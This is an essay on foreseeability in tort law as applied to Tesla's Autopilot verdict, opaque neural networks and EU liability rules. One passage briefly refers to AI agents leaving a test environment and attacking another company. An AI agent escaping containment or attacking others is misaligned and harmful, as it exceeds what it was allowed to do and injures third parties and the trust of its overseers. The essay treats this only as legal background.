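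Tesla had put its warnings in a manual on the car's touchscreen, and the plaintiffs called them "inadequate due to their inaccessibility", according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Autopilot Suit Over Fatal Florida Crash Goes to Trial* (2025). The Chamber answers that Florida manufacturers need not warn of obvious dangers, such as speeding through a stop sign while looking for a phone. It is right about that danger, but it is not obvious that a car will drive into a parked vehicle it has detected, and McGee evidently did not expect it to. The dashboard message about braking is a better defence than the argument that the danger was obvious.

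### What the jury had to find foreseeable

Florida courts use two tests for a defective design. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect "when used as intended or in a reasonably foreseeable manner". Under the risk-utility test, the plaintiff must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks, and that the product was not reasonably safe without it. For the three alleged defects, these tests required the jury to find that some things were foreseeable, but did not require that finding for others.

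| Event | Did it have to be foreseeable? |
|---|---|
| Drivers use Autopilot on unsuitable roads | Yes, for the claim about roads |
| Drivers stop watching the road while Autopilot steers | Yes, for the claim about monitoring |
| A car on Autopilot heads for an obstacle outside its lane | Yes, for the claim about braking |
| A driver drops his phone while holding down the accelerator | No |
| A parked Tahoe is pushed into two people | No |

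Tesla could hardly deny that it had foreseen inattention and use on the wrong roads, since it warned drivers against both and its cars counted strikeouts. Its supporters don't really deny it either. The Chamber writes that there have been reckless drivers for as long as there have been cars, but mainly argues that a manufacturer is not the insurer of every foreseeable accident. Florida courts agree, so the plaintiffs also had to show that a better design was reasonable by 2019 standards.

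The jury did not need to know why the learned component's output had no effect, because all three alleged defects lay in decisions people had made about where the system could run, how it checked the driver and when it braked. Marquette Law School's *Yet Another Fatal “Autopilot” Crash* (2026) reports that Cummings testified she did not know why the car ignored the edge of the road after recognising it.

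### The verdict and the appeal

The jury set compensatory damages at $129 million. It assigned 67 per cent of the responsibility to McGee and 33 per cent to Tesla, according to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). Tesla's share of the compensatory damages was therefore $42.57 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which brought Tesla's total to about $243 million.

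Punitive damages require much more than a foreseeable accident. Florida requires clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence, and its Supreme Court has compared the necessary recklessness to that of manslaughter. Earlier in 2025, a Florida appeal court rejected punitive damages against Tesla in another Autopilot case, *Tesla v. Banner*. The court reasoned that Autopilot was state of the art and Tesla had repeatedly warned against misuse, so the plaintiff could not show that Tesla knew, or should have known, that the system was likely to cause death or serious injury. The Chamber calls the facts of the two cases nearly identical. *Banner* is probably Tesla's best argument on appeal, because federal judges applying Florida law normally follow the state's appeal courts.

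The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) also objects that the jury held the driver primarily responsible. This objection is weaker because a percentage of fault compares the two parties but does not measure how badly either behaved.

The size of the award may also change. Florida generally caps punitive damages at three times compensatory damages. Bloom calculated the cap from the full $129 million in compensatory damages, which allows up to $387 million. Tesla and the Chamber calculate it from Tesla's share alone, which allows about $128 million. The Chamber cites a 2023 Florida Supreme Court decision that used a defendant's share.

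Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the trial evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit and was still urging the court to set the verdict aside on 9 November 2026 (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026).

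The Chamber warns the appeal court that the verdict will act as an "innovation tax", because Tesla might have avoided liability by offering no driver assistance. An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replies that liability encourages companies to make safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). Who is right depends partly on whether Autopilot prevents more crashes than it causes, which the parties disputed at trial. But a company can also reduce its exposure by keeping the system and making strikeouts last longer, which costs much less than removing it.

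### Duty, breach and proximate cause

The claims against Tesla were for product liability, where foreseeability has a smaller role than in negligence. A plaintiff suing for negligence must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it and caused an injury closely enough linked to the breach. Lawyers call that last requirement proximate cause. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) describes how American courts consider foreseeability at three stages.

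| Stage | Who decides | What must be foreseeable |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | Judge | Varies by state: the particular injury, a class of risk, or nothing |
| Breach | Jury | That the conduct could injure someone, and how badly |
| Proximate cause | Jury | Harm of the same general nature as the injury |

The duty stage matters because a judge who finds no duty can end the case before a jury hears it. In *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), the New York judge Benjamin Cardozo held that a carmaker could owe a duty to anyone whose injury it should foresee, not just the buyer. He set a limit in *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928). A railway guard had caused a passenger to drop a package of fireworks, which exploded and injured Helen Palsgraf some distance away. Cardozo held that the railway owed her no duty, because nobody could have foreseen danger to a person standing there. The dissenting judge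 thought people owe a duty to everyone, and that a jury should consider foreseeability under proximate cause. Arizona and Wisconsin have since removed foreseeability from the duty stage, but most states have kept it.

Courts often allow a claim even when the harm came about in a bizarre way. In *Bunting v. Hogsett*, a collision sent a railway engine around a circular track until it crashed again and injured a passenger. In a 1938 New York case, a taxi hit a building and loosened a stone, which fell and killed a bystander while people were removing the taxi. The courts found both injuries foreseeable.

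Two British cases show that liability can depend on how the court describes the harm. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workers left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole, and a boy knocked one in. It exploded and burned him badly. The House of Lords held the workers' employer liable because burns were foreseeable, even though an explosion was not. In *Doughty v Turner* (1964), an asbestos-cement cover slid into a vat of molten chemicals, which erupted a minute or two later and burned a worker. The Court of Appeal rejected his claim because nobody had known that the cover could react this way. It refused to treat the eruption as a kind of splash, which would have been foreseeable. If the judges had described the harm as "burns from the vat", he would probably have won.

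### How broadly to describe the harm

After an accident, the defendant usually describes the event narrowly and the plaintiffs describe it broadly, because a broadly described risk is easier to foresee. In this case, Tesla described a man who "started rummaging around" for his phone while speeding in the dark. The plaintiffs focused on drivers who trust Autopilot too much.

The broad description is better for deciding whether there was a breach. Juries weigh the likelihood and severity of harm against the available precautions, and a precaution works against a whole class of accidents. Suppose that misuse of a driver-assistance system on unsuitable roads kills five people a year in a fleet of 500,000 cars. If each death counts as a loss of $10 million, the expected loss is $100 per car per year. Blocking the system on those roads is worthwhile if it costs the average owner less than that,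 including the cost of any crashes the system would have prevented there. If an engineer considers only crashes in which a driver drops his phone and hits a parked Tahoe beside two people, the expected loss might be a tenth of a cent, which justifies no precaution. Every fatal crash is equally improbable when described in such detail, so a court that always used the narrow description would never find a breach.

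The description can also be too broad, since "someone gets hurt" is foreseeable for every car. American courts have a fairly good rule for choosing between the extremes, which the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law, adopts. A negligent party is liable for harm that results from the risks that made its conduct negligent. If Tesla was at fault for letting inattentive drivers use Autopilot near junctions, the collision on Card Sound Road falls within that risk, but a battery fire on the same road caused by an unrelated fault would not. This rule leaves room for argument, as *Doughty* shows, but it ties the description to what the defendant should have done differently.

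### Does a neural network create a foreseeability gap?

Several legal scholars think learned behaviour is a problem for these doctrines. In Abungu's summary, Yavar Bathaee points out that a model can rely on patterns no person can visualise. If even its builders cannot foresee what it will do, a court can hardly expect a reasonable person to. This is true of particular outputs, but it is foreseeable that the model will sometimes be wrong.

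A gap does exist when the kind of harm is new. Before anyone had seen AI agents leave a test environment, a developer could have argued that an agent's attack on another company was unforeseeable, but OpenAI could not easily have argued this in July 2026. In other cases, a company foresees some deaths and takes every reasonable precaution, but its product still kills someone. The plaintiff may then lose because the company did not breach its duty of care, even though the death was foreseeable. People who think the victim should be compensated anyway are arguing for liability without fault.

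Yaniv Benhamou and Justine Ferland argue that a plaintiff who cannot reconstruct how a system reached its decision will probably be unable to prove breach or causation. The Tesla plaintiffs won even though their own expert could not explain the car's behaviour, but they could point to missing safeguards around the learned component. A patient would have a much harder case if the software analysing their scan failed within its intended use, with a doctor checking the results.

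Gabriel Weil proposes that courts hold developers liable if they could have anticipated the general risk, even if the specific harm was unforeseeable. Maarten Herbosch similarly thinks that a foreseeable category of harm should be enough, and that negligence law needs only modest adjustments. Their position fits the older cases well, including the one in which nobody foresaw that a railway engine would go round in a circle. It still needs a rule for how generally the risk may be described, and the *Restatement*'s would work. Without one, plaintiffs will choose whatever description wins their case.

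Abungu goes further and argues that opacity and unpredictability result from developers' "abstraction choices", because developers often give up interpretability to gain accuracy and efficiency. He concludes that they should not escape liability on the ground that their system surprised them. He proposes that judges recognise a duty based on broad categories, such as physical injury from an agent's malfunction, misalignment or misuse, and leave the detailed questions to the jury when it decides breach and proximate cause. His proposal covers AI agents that carry out tasks with little or no human oversight, so it would not apply to Autopilot.

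The argument about choices is strongest where a developer had a more predictable option. Uber could have kept a pedestrian's earlier positions when her label changed, and OpenAI could have kept its agents off the internet. The argument is weaker for the neural network itself. Abungu acknowledges that deep neural networks are almost impossible to interpret and that research on the problem has a long way to go. If nobody can build an interpretable pedestrian detector that works as well as an opaque one, the developer must choose between an opaque detector, a less effective interpretable one and none, and the opaque one may save the most lives.

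His reform of the duty stage doesn't depend on that argument. A developer that releases an autonomous agent can foresee that it might injure someone, so it makes little sense to dismiss a claim because nobody foresaw the mechanism. But the proposed categories are so broad that they would cover almost any injury an agent could cause. In practice, the reform would work much like the rule in Arizona and Wisconsin, where judges don't consider foreseeability when deciding whether there was a duty. More cases would reach a jury, which could still find that the developer had been careful.

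Matthew van der Merwe and colleagues think it is unclear how courts will decide whether an injury involving AI was unforeseeable. The Tesla cases partly support this view. *Banner* and *Benavides* produced opposite results on punitive damages for the same product under the same state's law. The Fukushima rulings diverged even more, although that accident involved no machine learning. The law was therefore already unpredictable, and neural networks give lawyers another way to describe an accident narrowly.

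### European rules on misuse and undiscoverable defects

Article 9 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to identify, before any accident, the "known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" of using the system as intended. The provider must also evaluate the risks that may arise from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which the Act defines as unintended use that may result from predictable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. Letting one's attention drift while the car steers would clearly qualify. Unlike the UN regulation on automated driving, Article 9 provides no simulated driver or other numerical test of what is foreseeable.

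This article of the AI Act would not have governed Autopilot directly, because the Act leaves cars to the EU's separate vehicle-approval rules. It matters more for products such as medical software, but even there a provider can satisfy it with a list of broad risks.

Directive 2024/2853 deals with compensation after an accident. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and member states have until that date to write it into national law. Products already on the market by then remain under the 1985 directive. The new directive explicitly treats software as a product. Victims do not have to prove negligence, but they must show that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it.

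A court applying the directive must consider how people can reasonably be expected to use the product. According to the preamble, this includes some misuse, such as that caused by a machine user's lack of concentration. The preamble also states that a manufacturer whose product can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this causes, which is close to Abungu's view. If a case is too technically complex for a victim to prove a defect, a court can presume one, provided the victim shows it is likely. This would partly solve the problem that Benhamou and Ferland describe.

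Tesla would probably have owed a different amount in *Benavides* under these rules. The directive does not allow a manufacturer to reduce its liability to a victim because a third party, such as McGee, was also at fault. Tesla would have had to pay all the compensatory damages and then try to recover part of them from McGee. On the jury's figures, that is $129 million instead of $42.57 million, though European courts usually award far less for such injuries. The directive does not provide for punitive damages.

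Manufacturers still have a defence if the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect while the product was under their control. The standard is the most advanced accessible knowledge, so a company cannot rely on its own ignorance. If a manufacturer keeps updating a car, this period of control can extend well beyond the sale. Finland and Luxembourg excluded the defence under the old directive, and the new directive lets member states keep such exclusions or, under stricter conditions, add new ones for particular kinds of product.

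This defence would not have helped Tesla with inattentive drivers, because that risk was already well known. For a failure of the learned component, the result depends on what "discover" means. Suppose a detector misses a person on crutches in unusual light. Engineers could have discovered this before release by running an image of that scene through the network, which takes a fraction of a second, but they had no way to know which of the countless possible images to run. A court could reasonably find either that the failure was discoverable or that it was not.

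An English case under the old directive supports the victim's claim. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), patients had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. Doctors knew that some donated blood was infected, but for part of the period they had no test to identify the infected bags. The judge held that the defence was unavailable once the risk was known, even if nobody could have found the defect in a particular bag. Makers of learned components similarly know that their products will fail on some inputs, but not which ones. The analogy is imperfect because only some bags were infected, whereas every copy of a network has the same weakness. A manufacturer could argue that this weakness is a separate defect that nobody had yet discovered. The court would then have to decide whether the defect was "misses some pedestrians" or "misses people on crutches in this light".
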